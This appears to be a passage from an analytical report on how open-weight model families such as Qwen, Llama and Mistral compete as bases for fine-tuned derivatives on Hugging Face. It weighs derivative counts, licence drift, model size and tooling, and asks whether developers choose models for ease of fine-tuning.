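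### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

The most popular base for new language-model derivatives has shifted from Mistral to Llama to Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models and calculated each family's monthly share of new derivatives. Mistral AI's share peaked at 57 per cent in December 2023. The share for Meta's Llama models was 25 per cent in November 2023, peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and fell to 11 per cent by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026.

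Lambert and Brand describe a fairly stable pattern over the whole period from May 2025 to March 2026. Qwen had at least 40 per cent and was growing slowly, Llama and Google's Gemma had about 10 per cent each, and Mistral AI, DeepSeek and many smaller laboratories shared most of the rest. Chinese developers together had 70 per cent in February 2026, so Qwen's Chinese competitors had about one per cent between them that month. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports a separate Stanford count, in which 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 had a Chinese base model.

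A base model's share of new derivatives can fall even as the number built on it rises. If developers publish 1,000 derivatives in one month and 440 are built on Llama, its share is 44 per cent. If they publish 5,000 in a later month and 550 are built on Llama, its share is 11 per cent, although its monthly count has risen by 110. Relative fitness also compares success with that of competitors, so share figures are suitable for studying selection, but they do not show that people stopped building on Llama.

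Lambert and Brand filtered the derivatives before calculating the shares. They read each derivative's parent from the "base_model" field and kept the derivative only if that parent was on their list of 1,500 models. The list leaves out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines. They then dropped derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads, as well as models that only repackage another model for use on a personal computer, for example in the GGUF or MLX file formats. Most of the remaining models are fine-tunes and adapters.

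A model is counted only if its named parent is on the list. If someone fine-tunes a community member's version of Llama and names that version as the parent, the new model isn't counted, even though it descends from Llama.

It is also hard to say exactly when Qwen took the lead from Llama, but it was probably around the end of 2024. Lambert and Brand place Llama's all-time lead in derivatives in the second half of 2024 and trace Qwen's real rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 that September. In the Stanford data, Alibaba and DeepSeek dominate uploads of fine-tuned models from January 2025. Lambert and Brand also write that Qwen became the leading choice of base model as early as June 2024, but they call that month an outlier and attribute it mostly to spam that got past their download filter, so the June figure is not good evidence for an earlier date.

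Spam can easily pass a filter based on downloads because Hugging Face counts any request for a model's file as a download, including requests from scripts. Suppose developers publish 2,000 genuine derivatives in a month, and 400 of them, or 20 per cent, are based on Qwen. If one account then uploads 2,000 worthless copies labelled as Qwen derivatives, and a script fetches each copy six times, Qwen's share rises to 2,400 out of 4,000, or 60 per cent.

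### Five totals for one family

Monthly shares show what developers are choosing now, while totals count everything they have published so far. Hugging Face gave a total for Qwen in its March 2026 survey and published further surveys in August and November. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quoted the August total, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gave the November one. KrASIA's *Qwen tops global open-source models* gave another total in January and attributed it to Hugging Face. Alibaba gave its own total in a statement emailed to journalists, Fortune (2026) reported.

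| Date in 2026 | Qwen derivatives | Source | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | More than 200,000 | KrASIA | Not stated |
| 17 March | More than 113,000 | Hugging Face | Derivatives of the Qwen family |
| 17 March | More than 200,000 | Hugging Face | Every model with a Qwen tag |
| 14 August | 151,448 | Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face | Qwen-based models on Hugging Face |
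| August | More than 300,000 | Fortune, quoting Alibaba | Not stated |
| 30 November | More than 170,000 | 凤凰网, reporting on Hugging Face's survey | Derivatives built on Qwen |

The headline count of Qwen derivatives fell by nearly half between January and March, probably because the January total used the looser rule, which counts every model with a Qwen tag.

Hugging Face's stricter totals of 113,000, 151,448 and more than 170,000 look more like a series. According to the August survey, Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year. At that rate the total would have reached 173,000 to 177,000 by the end of November, which agrees with the last figure. The March figure of 113,000 fits less well and may come from older data or a narrower definition. Adding the same daily gain to it gives at most about 142,000 by the end of July, short of 151,448.

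Alibaba's figure is about twice Hugging Face's for the same month. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* noted this gap and a similar one in downloads, where Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion and Hugging Face recorded about 2 billion. Hugging Face's count would not include derivatives published on ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site. Without Alibaba's counting rules, nobody can tell how much of the difference this explains.

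In the August survey, Google's models had 82,506 derivatives. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models, which puts Meta at about 58,000, and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone, which puts Llama at about 32,000. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives, ahead of Meta. Many of the models it publishes are versions of Qwen models, so a count that traced each derivative back to its original model would credit part of Unsloth's total to Qwen.

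### Converted copies, adapters and fine-tunes

Many derivatives are the same model in another format. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarised the August survey, the Hugging Face Hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models. Qwen's own team published 54 of them, and other people published the rest. GGUF files run on ordinary computers with the program llama.cpp, and the conversion usually includes quantization. These copies reflect demand for running Qwen models rather than training them.

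Conversions are also the fastest-growing part of the record. Over seven months, the number of repositories (the site's project pages) that declared the GGUF format grew by 464 per cent, while the number declaring Transformers, the standard software library for training and running language models, grew by 16 per cent. Companies make conversions too. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that most American open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters released in those months were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or hardware-specific versions of Chinese models. The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted models of this size but no original ones.

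If all 28,531 conversions are part of Qwen's total of 151,448, removing them leaves 122,917. That is still 1.5 times Google's 82,506, even if none of Google's derivatives were conversions. So conversions enlarge Qwen's lead over Google, but Qwen would still lead without them.

An undated table on Hugging Face, *hf derivatives monthly*, lists the 20 organisations with the most derivatives and divides the derivatives by type. Its total for Qwen is between those in the March and August surveys, so the table probably dates from the spring or early summer of 2026. The table lists Meta as both "meta" and "facebook", and the figures below combine the two. The totals include a small number of derivatives that the table classes as "other".

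| Organisation | Base models | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantized | All derivatives | Derivatives per base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 271 | 28,908 | 94,320 | 9,564 | 134,553 | 497 |
| Google | 350 | 32,433 | 38,865 | 3,187 | 74,703 | 213 |
| Meta | 476 | 33,112 | 14,849 | 4,028 | 52,934 | 111 |
| Black Forest Labs | 17 | 812 | 37,779 | 211 | 38,823 | 2,284 |
| Mistral AI | 55 | 4,388 | 5,974 | 2,116 | 13,554 | 246 |
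| DeepSeek | 68 | 3,131 | 2,100 | 1,748 | 7,439 | 109 |

Qwen leads because of its adapters. It has about two and a half times as many as Google, but fewer full fine-tunes than Google or Meta. The next table shows each organisation's percentage of the top 20's derivatives.

| Organisation | All derivatives | Without quantized copies | Fine-tunes only | Adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 31.7 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 41.8 |
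| Google | 17.6 | 18.0 | 19.5 | 17.2 |
| Meta | 12.5 | 12.3 | 19.9 | 6.6 |
| Black Forest Labs | 9.2 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 16.7 |

Leaving out quantized copies barely changes the shares, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The table has only 9,564 quantized copies of Qwen models, a third of the 28,531 GGUF conversions in the August survey, so its compiler must have missed or excluded most of them. The table also omits Unsloth, which ranked third in the August survey. It records no merges for any of the 20 organisations, although merging is common among hobbyists, so the compiler may have put merges under "other". These discrepancies are hard to resolve because the table has no published rules.

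Qwen's share of derivatives is 31.7 per cent in this table and 69 per cent in Lambert and Brand's figures for February 2026. The two are compatible because the table counts derivatives from every year, so organisations that released models early have had longer to collect them, whereas Lambert and Brand counted only one month's new derivatives. The table also includes image, speech and robotics models, while their figures cover only language models.

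The per-model averages come closer to measuring a base model's fitness. Qwen has more derivatives than Google partly because its models attract more on average, 497 each against 213. Meta's average is low because its "facebook" entry lists 404 base models that average only 35 derivatives each. The 72 models in its "meta" entry average 539, slightly more than Qwen's. These averages can mislead, since a few popular models may account for most of a family's derivatives, and the table probably omits base models that nobody has modified.

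Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image generators, averages by far the most derivatives per model, and 97 per cent of those derivatives are adapters. Laufer and colleagues also found that its FLUX.1-dev model had more children than any other model on the site in 2025. But FLUX.1-dev does not compete with Qwen's language models for developers.

### How concentrated the distribution is

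A small share of models receives nearly all downloads on Hugging Face. In March 2026, the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01 per cent of the total, accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. In the August survey, 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, and 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. In the March survey, only about half of models had fewer than 200, so the two surveys probably counted differently.

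The most downloaded models are mostly not the ones developers are now adapting. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded date from 2022, and none from 2026. One small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, while *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) recorded only 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Software that repeatedly fetches the same file can produce such numbers, so downloads are a poor measure of how many derivatives a model has.

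Industry's share of model downloads fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent, according to data from Longpre and colleagues cited in Hugging Face's March survey. Many independents republish modified models, so a growing share of what people use comes from someone other than the laboratory that trained the original model.

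Derivatives are also concentrated. Qwen and Google together have almost half of the 423,899 derivatives in the table of 20 organisations, and Qwen has about 45 times as many as the last-placed organisation. Concentration is probably higher still among individual models, and Laufer and colleagues' data can be used to measure it. They counted 191,072 pairs of a parent and its fine-tune, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings (fine-tunes of the same parent).

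Four fine-tunes of the same parent model form six pairs of siblings, and 500 form 124,750. Each pair has two members, so the average number of siblings per fine-tune is twice the number of pairs divided by the number of fine-tunes, or about 1,250 using Laufer and colleagues' figures. A typical parent has far fewer children than that, but most fine-tunes must come from a few very large families, and at least one parent must have more than 1,250 children.

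Most lineages in the same data are short. Laufer and colleagues found 40,922 chains of a parent, its fine-tune and a fine-tune of that fine-tune. Each fine-tune has only one parent in their data, so each chain represents one model with a grandparent, and these models make up only 21 per cent of fine-tunes. About 6 per cent have a great-grandparent, though the deepest lineages reach nearly 40 generations. Any effect of repeated fine-tuning on fine-tunability would therefore be mostly limited to a minority of models.

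The ten largest families in the 2025 data followed S-shaped curves, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off. Interest in individual models fades quickly, and Hugging Face's March survey cites an average of about six weeks of active engagement. Qwen's gain of roughly 200 derivatives a day throughout early 2026 is therefore unusual and, according to the August survey, suggests that new releases alone do not explain the family's growth.

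### What derivatives inherit on paper

Laufer and colleagues also studied how derivatives differ from their parents. They treated a model's published labels, such as its task, licence, languages and software library, as its genes. They collected the 1.25 million model cards, which are the documentation pages that publishers write.

To compare two models, the researchers turned each model's labels into a list of numbers, one per term. They gave rare terms more weight because sharing an unusual label is stronger evidence of similarity than sharing one that nearly every model has. The cosine similarity of two lists runs from 0, when the models share no terms, to 1, when their terms have identical proportions. With equal weights, it is the number of shared terms divided by the square root of the product of the two models' term counts.

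Suppose a parent has six labels: text generation, Transformers, the Llama 3 licence, English, French and German. One fine-tune has five: text generation, Transformers, the Apache 2.0 licence, English and the name of a training tool. A second has the same five plus the name of a dataset. Each fine-tune shares three labels with the parent, so their similarities to it are 3/√30 = 0.55 and 3/√36 = 0.5. The fine-tunes share five labels with each other, so their similarity is 5/√30 = 0.91.

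Laufer and colleagues found this family pattern on average across Hugging Face. If each child independently changed a random 10 per cent of its parent's traits, it would match the parent on 90 per cent, but two siblings would match each other on only about 81 per cent.

The pattern held for all three similarity measures the researchers tried, on both labels and model cards. But they sampled from all sibling pairs, so the result mostly describes the largest families. A parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 pairs to the pool, while a parent with five contributes ten.

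The researchers also examined which way individual traits change. Derivatives had a different licence from their parent in 15 per cent of 320,065 cases. For each pair among the 20 most common licences, the researchers noted which one more often replaced the other, then looked for a single ordering of the licences in which most changes run from earlier to later ones. The best ordering matched 94 per cent of the pairs and 84 per cent of the individual changes, whereas random changes would fit even the best ordering only about half the time.

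Restrictive licences come near the beginning of that ordering and permissive ones near the end. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the licence too. Derivatives of Gemma models most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which impose neither condition. Derivatives of models under Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use tend to drop that restriction. Copyleft licences, which let people modify a work if they share the result on the same terms, also come late in the ordering.

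Such a switch may breach the parent's licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that publishers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce the same pattern, though, since a publisher who never read the Gemma licence might choose the most familiar licence from a menu.

This drift belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Permissive licences become more common because publishers change the licence label when they make a derivative, and this would happen even if permissively licensed parents had no more derivatives than others.

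Other traits also change in a consistent direction:

- Derivatives usually list fewer languages than their parents, and the ones that remain are mostly English. There was no comparable shift towards Chinese, despite the growing number of Chinese models.
- The task label changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of these changes fitted one ordering. Broadly, it runs from processing raw text or speech, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning.
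- A parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30 per cent of derivatives have a card that describes itself as automatically generated, a phrase that training software inserts.

Laufer and colleagues infer that models evolve in response to market pressures and developers' habits, and they offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. But they measured descriptions of models, not their weights. If a developer fine-tunes a model that can write in eight languages and lists only English for the new one, it may still write well in the other seven. Two fine-tunes may have similar descriptions because the same software filled in their labels, even though their weights changed in unrelated ways. Changes to Hugging Face's forms can also look like changes in models. For example, the site began recording creation dates in March 2022 and assigned that date to every older model,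 which may make those models look more alike.

Their results are therefore good evidence that publishers change descriptions in predictable ways. They don't show whether easily fine-tuned parents have easily fine-tuned offspring, and the labels don't include fine-tunability.

### Missing parents, middlemen and machines

Some publishers never name a parent model, so counts of declared derivatives may miss many models. In March 2026, the stricter and looser totals for Qwen differed by about 87,000 models. Some of these may only mention Qwen, but others are probably derivatives with no declared parent. Nobody has shown that such omissions are equally common across families, so they may distort comparisons. They could be less common in some families because software that fills in the parent field automatically would raise the declared counts of whichever models its users prefer.

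Publishers can also name a parent that is itself a copy. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's version of a Qwen model may accurately list that version as the parent. The fine-tune then counts as a direct child of Unsloth's version, and Qwen gets credit only when all descendants are counted. Related models can also appear unrelated. Alibaba released Qwen1.5 in several sizes, and Laufer and colleagues treated each size as the founder of a separate family because none is listed as another's parent.

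Automated uploads make the number of derivatives a poor measure of how often developers choose a base model. A developer whose script trains and uploads 500 adapters overnight has chosen a base model once but adds 500 to its count. In September 2026, according to 凤凰网, programs that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, including datasets and applications as well as models.

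Older entries may have the same problem. Gensyn ranks nineteenth of the 20 organisations in the table, with 3,183 derivatives of only five base models, and all but seven of those derivatives are fine-tunes. Thousands of people might have chosen those models independently, but one automated project could produce the same figures. The number of distinct accounts that published derivatives of each model would better indicate how many developers chose it, but none of these sources reports that number.

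Many people use DeepSeek's models without publishing derivatives of them. In June 2025 these models handled up to 75.6 per cent of the text that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, and in January 2026 they still handled 31.1 per cent. Yet DeepSeek is only twelfth in the table of derivatives, with about half as many as Mistral AI. Lambert and Brand attribute its popularity to heavy use of a few flagship models rather than a broad set of derivatives.

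Private derivatives are the largest unknown. A bank that fine-tunes Llama on its customers' letters has no reason to publish the result, and on Hugging Face its work appears at most as one more download. Lambert and Brand note that even a large deployment may download a model only once and then run its own copy. Published derivatives therefore come from those willing to share their work, such as hobbyists, students, researchers and companies that want publicity. If businesses prefer different base models from these groups, that preference will not appear in the public counts.

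## Do developers choose base models because they are easy to fine-tune?

Qwen's lead in derivatives does not show why developers chose it. Asking them would be more direct, but the studies that come closest to this do not rank ease of fine-tuning against a model's other features.

### What developers say they look for

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 people who had each published between 4 and 2,500 models on Hugging Face. The team's copy of the site dates from August 2022, before ChatGPT, so the answers are not evidence about today's Qwen or Llama. Most interviewees fine-tuned existing models, and they followed similar steps. They decided whether an existing model would do, searched for candidates, tried them on their own task and put one to use.

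Of the signals that engineers also use to judge ordinary software, popularity was the most helpful for choosing a model, ahead of quality and maintenance. One interviewee said that a model with many downloads could be a good place to start. Engineers also wanted to know what data a model was trained on, whether they could reproduce its published results, and how easily it would run on other hardware.

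Interviewees commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta, partly because the models were "straightforward to fine-tune". Some said that quality and maintenance mattered less provided a model was fine-tunable, which makes fine-tunability a minimum requirement rather than a way to compare models. Only one of the 12 interviewees complained that some models were hard to change for a new task, while ten complained of missing information and nine of models that did not perform as their publishers claimed.

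Some interviewees downloaded a few models, fine-tuned each one and compared the results. A developer who does this is selecting for performance after fine-tuning, but popularity guides which models they try. If they try only the three best-known models of a suitable size, they will miss an obscure model that trains better than all three.

*ReqBrain* (2025), a project to generate software requirements, also used a fine-tuning trial to choose between versions of a model, but only after narrowing the candidates by size. It settled on models with seven billion parameters as a compromise between performance and computing cost, then fine-tuned two versions of Falcon-7B. The instruction-trained version did better than the pretrained-only one, and the project then worked mostly with instruction-trained models from several families.

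*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) covers agents, which are systems that use a language model and other software to carry out multi-step tasks. Between April and November 2025, the team interviewed the developers of 20 agents in real use and surveyed 306 practitioners. Seventeen of the 20 agents ran on closed models, which their developers chose by testing the most capable models they could get and keeping whichever did best on their own work. The other three used open-weight models because of constraints such as the cost of a very large workload or rules against sharing sensitive data. The researchers do not list ease of training among the reasons.

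A third kind of evidence comes from Hugging Face's discussion pages. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 threads about 38 models, half about text models and half about models that also handle images or other media. The table shows the five most common topics in each half.

| Text models | Threads | Multimodal models | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to download | 69 | Quality of the output | 46 |
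| Requests for a citable identifier | 42 | Calling the model from code | 40 |
| Deployment | 25 | Deployment | 35 |
| Calling the model from code | 21 | Fine-tuning | 28 |
| Fine-tuning | 21 | Documentation | 26 |

Fine-tuning is a common concern in both halves, and about a fifth of the threads on it came from people asking how to do it at all. The threads show where fine-tuners get stuck, but they don't show why people picked the model. For example, one user who wanted a model for Korean asked whether to start from the pretrained-only or the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1, but had already chosen the family. Only 3 of the 662 threads compared a model with a competitor, which is unsurprising because people who rejected a model have little reason to post on its page.

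### Being able to modify a model, and finding it easy

Many statements about openness seem to support the idea that developers select for fine-tunability. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists modifiability among the reasons for adopting open models, along with privacy, security, control and lower cost. *DP-SelFT* (2026), a paper on private training, argues that many organisations fine-tune an open model on their own machines even when a closed one is better, because sending the data to an outside company may break the rules and providers often allow customers to fine-tune only some of their closed models. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no figures to support it.

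These are reasons to prefer an open-weight model to a closed one, but they can't explain a preference for Qwen over Llama, because anyone can download and modify either. In the Price equation, a trait that every candidate has to the same degree has zero covariance with the number of derivatives. A law firm that must keep its clients' files in the building needs some model that it can train there. One such model may reach the same accuracy as another with half the training, but this affects the firm's choice only if someone compares them.

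### Other reasons to pick a model

According to baeke.info (2026), Hugging Face's August 2026 survey attributes Qwen's lead to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence, but does not list ease of training among the reasons.

Size probably has the most direct effect, because it determines whether a developer can train a model at all. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44 per cent of the downloads in that range. The Qwen3 generation has 66 models, so a developer can usually find one that fits the available hardware. Fine-tuning discussions on Hugging Face also concentrate on smaller models.

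The licence matters partly for its legal terms and partly because it can restrict access to the model. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model. Meta attaches its own conditions to Llama, and users must apply before they can download it. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that most complaints about access concerned Llama models. One applicant who gave "independent researcher" as an affiliation was refused without a reason, and another was still waiting after three days for permission that normally took less than two hours. Llama still became the most popular base for new derivatives under these conditions. Many publishers replace a restrictive licence anyway, so the delay may put them off more than the legal terms do. The Open Source Initiative notes that it approves the licences of only five of the ten most-used open models in a 2026 Mozilla report.

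Frequent releases keep developers aware of a model family. Hugging Face found that organisations that stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly. Llama is a partial exception. Its share of new derivatives held steady from May 2025 to March 2026, although Meta released few models in that time.

In *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert names high benchmark scores as the main reason for the adoption of Chinese models, and treats licences, sizes, documentation and contact with developers as secondary. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to take the best model by default.

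The dates complicate the explanation that developers chose Qwen for its quality. Qwen's rise in derivatives began with the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024. Chinese open models didn't overtake American ones on Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers from two models, until that December, and they did so thanks to DeepSeek V3. A ranking of the best models of any size also doesn't show which is best for a developer who can train only eight billion parameters. Quality may still explain the choice if Qwen was the best family at the sizes developers could train, but testing that requires a separate comparison at each size.

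Good tools can make a model easier to fine-tune without any difference in its weights. Unsloth's prepared versions of popular models and its training software both do this. *Narrowing the Gap* (2025) used the software to train two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B on students' programming errors, with a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. The software worked for both families, so in this case it did not favour Qwen.

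Missing software support can rule a model out. One user in the Hugging Face threads followed the recommended steps for Mistral 7B but could not run it because the Transformers library did not yet support its architecture. An engineer interviewed by Jiang and colleagues would not use a "weird architecture" even if its published results were better. Two models with equally adaptable weights can therefore differ greatly in how many people manage to adapt them.

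Tutorials have a similar effect. *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) describes a contest whose organisers asked entrants to fine-tune an open model on one graphics card within 24 hours and helped write guides for beginners. Most entrants focused on choosing training data and adjusting the settings of popular fine-tuning libraries. A newcomer with one day will probably start from a model that the guides and libraries already cover.

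The last explanation is that developers use what others use. *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual search on Hugging Face, in which a developer picks one of 44 task labels and then sorts the results by trending status, downloads, likes or date. Every ordering except date depends on what other people have done. In the paper's data, from around early 2024, the median model among the 253,561 with a usable description had two downloads in the past month and no likes. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, describes a cycle in which offering a model family in more sizes attracts more developers, whose fine-tunes and tools then make the family more attractive to others.

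Copying other developers' choices can preserve a model's lead but is unlikely to create one. If model A has 60 derivatives, model B has 40, and each new developer copies a randomly chosen earlier one, A's expected share stays at 60 per cent. Under this rule, Qwen would not be expected to rise from almost none of the new derivatives to most of them in two years. If developers always chose the leading model, the leader would never change, yet the lead has passed from Mistral to Llama to Qwen. Something other than copying must have moved enough developers first for the lead to change.

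### Llama 3 at its peak

If developers chose base models for fine-tunability, a family that was unusually hard to fine-tune should have become less popular. Llama 3 may be such a family, because Meta pretrained its eight-billion-parameter version on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining can make a small model harder to fine-tune. Yet Llama's share of new derivatives did not peak until August 2024, four months after the release of the first Llama 3 models and a month after that of the more popular Llama 3.1.

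This counts against the idea that developers noticed a loss of fine-tunability and avoided it, but it counts for less if there was no loss to notice. Nobody has shown that Llama-3-8B was pretrained past the point where it fine-tunes best, and the evidence of such losses comes from smaller models. The comparison also needs the same measurement for the models developers could have chosen instead in 2024, because if those had also had very long pretraining, Llama 3 may have been no worse to fine-tune. Llama's derivative share also pools models of every size, and a larger model trained on the same text has fewer tokens per parameter.

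Even a real loss might not have changed anyone's choice. If Llama scored 70 on a task before fine-tuning and 78 afterwards, while a rival went from 65 to 75, the rival would gain more, but a developer comparing the finished models would still pick Llama. The loss that Springer and colleagues measured was only two or three per cent, which a hobbyist with one training run could easily mistake for chance. Llama's peak is therefore decent evidence that small differences in fine-tunability did not drive the market in 2024, but we can't infer much from it about the effect of large differences.

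### Qwen before the reinforcement-learning studies

Qwen responded much better than Llama to reinforcement learning on mathematics in the OctoThinker experiments. If this advantage in fine-tuning explained Qwen's popularity, Qwen should have become popular after people learned of it.

Qwen's rise began in September 2024, and the studies that compared it with Llama came out in 2025, so the published findings cannot have started the rise.

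Developers who fine-tuned two models side by side could have noticed that one learned better long before any paper was published on it. The studies might also have contributed to the continued growth of Qwen's share through 2025 and into 2026. But Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and these new models explain the growth at least as well. Most Qwen derivatives are adapters, and the counts do not record whether developers trained them with reinforcement learning or on ordinary example texts.

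Fine-tunability could also have spread without anyone choosing it. The OctoThinker team trained Llama further on mathematical text, which made it more responsive to reinforcement learning and also raised its score on arithmetic problems before any reinforcement learning. A developer who picked the model with the better mathematics score would often have picked the more responsive one as well. Similarly, when animal breeders choose parents for one trait, they also shift others that tend to go with it. Choosing models this way would raise the average responsiveness of those in use for as long as the two traits went together, which they did not always do among the OctoThinker models.

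### Running DeepSeek, modifying Qwen

In mid-2025, DeepSeek led in use on OpenRouter, while Qwen led in derivatives. If developers always chose models for their general quality or fame, the same family should have led in both. People who want to modify a model evidently look for something that doesn't matter to people who only run one.

Small size is the obvious candidate for a trait that makes a model easy to fine-tune. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 336 gigabytes, so a developer needs at least five 80-gigabyte graphics cards just to hold them before training starts. Qwen3-32B, the largest model that the programming-education researchers trained, takes up 16 gigabytes at the same precision. On OpenRouter, by contrast, users pay for the text they process and don't have to load the model themselves. Lambert and Brand found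 that DeepSeek had 47 per cent of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, the only size range in which Qwen has no clear lead.

DeepSeek has built some of its smaller models on other companies' models. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. It is among the most downloaded models between 10 and 50 billion parameters.

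Smaller models are easier to modify in the sense that more people can afford to do it, but they may learn less from a given amount of training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that smaller models started to lose plasticity after less text. Developers who choose the smallest adequate model could therefore be choosing one that learns less readily than a larger model from the same family.

Size explains Llama's figures less well. Llama's share of text on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, but it kept about a tenth of new derivatives. (OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used models each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them.) Perhaps Llama trains well, or perhaps developers had working scripts, familiar tools and earlier derivatives to compare with. To separate trainability from these advantages, researchers would have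 to compare models of similar size, but the published derivative shares do not break down each family by size.

### How much demand for fine-tuning is left?

Selection by fine-tuners matters less if few people need to fine-tune. Developers can often get the behaviour they want by writing better instructions or giving the model documents and tools, and this becomes more attractive as models improve.

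The interviews by Pan and colleagues support that view. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training. Two said that existing models already met their needs. Others pointed to the work involved and the risk of having to repeat it when a better version of the model came out. Of the other six teams, five trained on examples and one used reinforcement learning. Three of those five did so only for some clients, where training data were available and the cost made sense.

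Other evidence from 2026 points to continuing demand for fine-tuning. Developers kept adding Qwen derivatives at a steady rate from January to July, though some of these were format conversions. Fine-tuning was among the five most common topics for both kinds of model that Liu, Yu and colleagues studied. Companies are also investing in fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, offers a fine-tuning service called Tinker, whose model options are all open-weight, according to Hugging Face. Cursor, which makes a code editor, fine-tuned its Composer model from a large Chinese model, according to Interconnects.

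These sources describe different people. Pan and colleagues began with contacts at large technology companies and then widened the search, and most of their teams were in the Americas. For many of these teams, an expensive closed model cost little compared with the salaries of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved. Hugging Face's figures come from people who publish models, many of them hobbyists and researchers. The proportion of AI users who fine-tune could therefore fall while the number of fine-tuned models keeps rising. The interviews took place in 2025, and the closed models the teams named, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, are no longer the strongest. Better closed models have probably made prompting even more attractive, but nobody has repeated the interviews.

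The remaining demand may come from developers who care more than average about how well a model trains. Three of the four teams that had to guarantee a fast response used further training, although four teams are too few to generalise from. Organisations that have private data, or that process so much text that a closed model costs too much, also have reasons to fine-tune even with better prompts. If such a team has to train again at each upgrade, a model that learns the task in one run instead of five saves money every time. But a team with strict privacy rules may accept whichever open model its security department approves.

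### An experiment that would settle the question

Comparing existing models will not show whether developers choose them for ease of fine-tuning, because there are too few models. Researchers could fine-tune 20 popular models of similar size on the same tasks and check whether the ones that learned best had the most derivatives. But they would also have to account for benchmark scores, licences, release dates, tool support and the popularity of each model's predecessor. With 20 models and at least six overlapping explanations, many different answers would fit the data.

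A laboratory could test this better by releasing pairs of models that differ only in how well they learn. Han and colleagues came close to producing such pairs by varying only the weight decay. The laboratory would publish both models on the same day, under neutral names, with the same licence, tools and documentation, and show them to visitors in random order. It would then count how many accounts published derivatives of each model, and how many developers returned to the same model for a second project, since by then they would know how well it trained.

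Half of the model pairs should come with published fine-tuning scores and half without. If developers favour the more fine-tunable model even without scores, they must be noticing the difference in their own trials. If they favour it only with scores, they care about fine-tunability but can't easily detect it. If they split evenly in both cases, a difference in fine-tunability of this size does not influence them.

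The number of model pairs matters as much as the number of developers. If 1,000 developers chose independently and had no preference, the split would typically differ from 50 per cent by about 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 55 to 45 would be unlikely to be luck. If they all copied 20 early adopters, the typical error would be about 11 points, and the same result could easily be luck. Ten or more pairs, released at different times and in different sizes, would show whether developers repeatedly choose the model that is easier to fine-tune or whether one model happened to get ahead early.

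Researchers could test some of the rival explanations more easily. A model's weights stay the same when a company changes its licence after release, or when a popular training library adds support for it months later. If the number of derivatives then jumped compared with similar models over the same weeks, the increase would show how much the old licence or the lack of library support had limited the model's use.

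## Have models that are hard to modify lost out?

Nobody has yet released pairs of models that differ only in how well they learn, so the nearest substitute is the history of the many models that seemed easier or harder to train than their rivals. If developers select for fine-tunability, models that were hard to modify should have attracted fewer derivatives than we would expect from their licence, quality and hardware cost.

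Image generators provide the clearest cases, because hobbyists train very many adapters for them, usually to add a character, a face or a drawing style. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer each step.

### Two Stable Diffusion models that disappointed hobbyists

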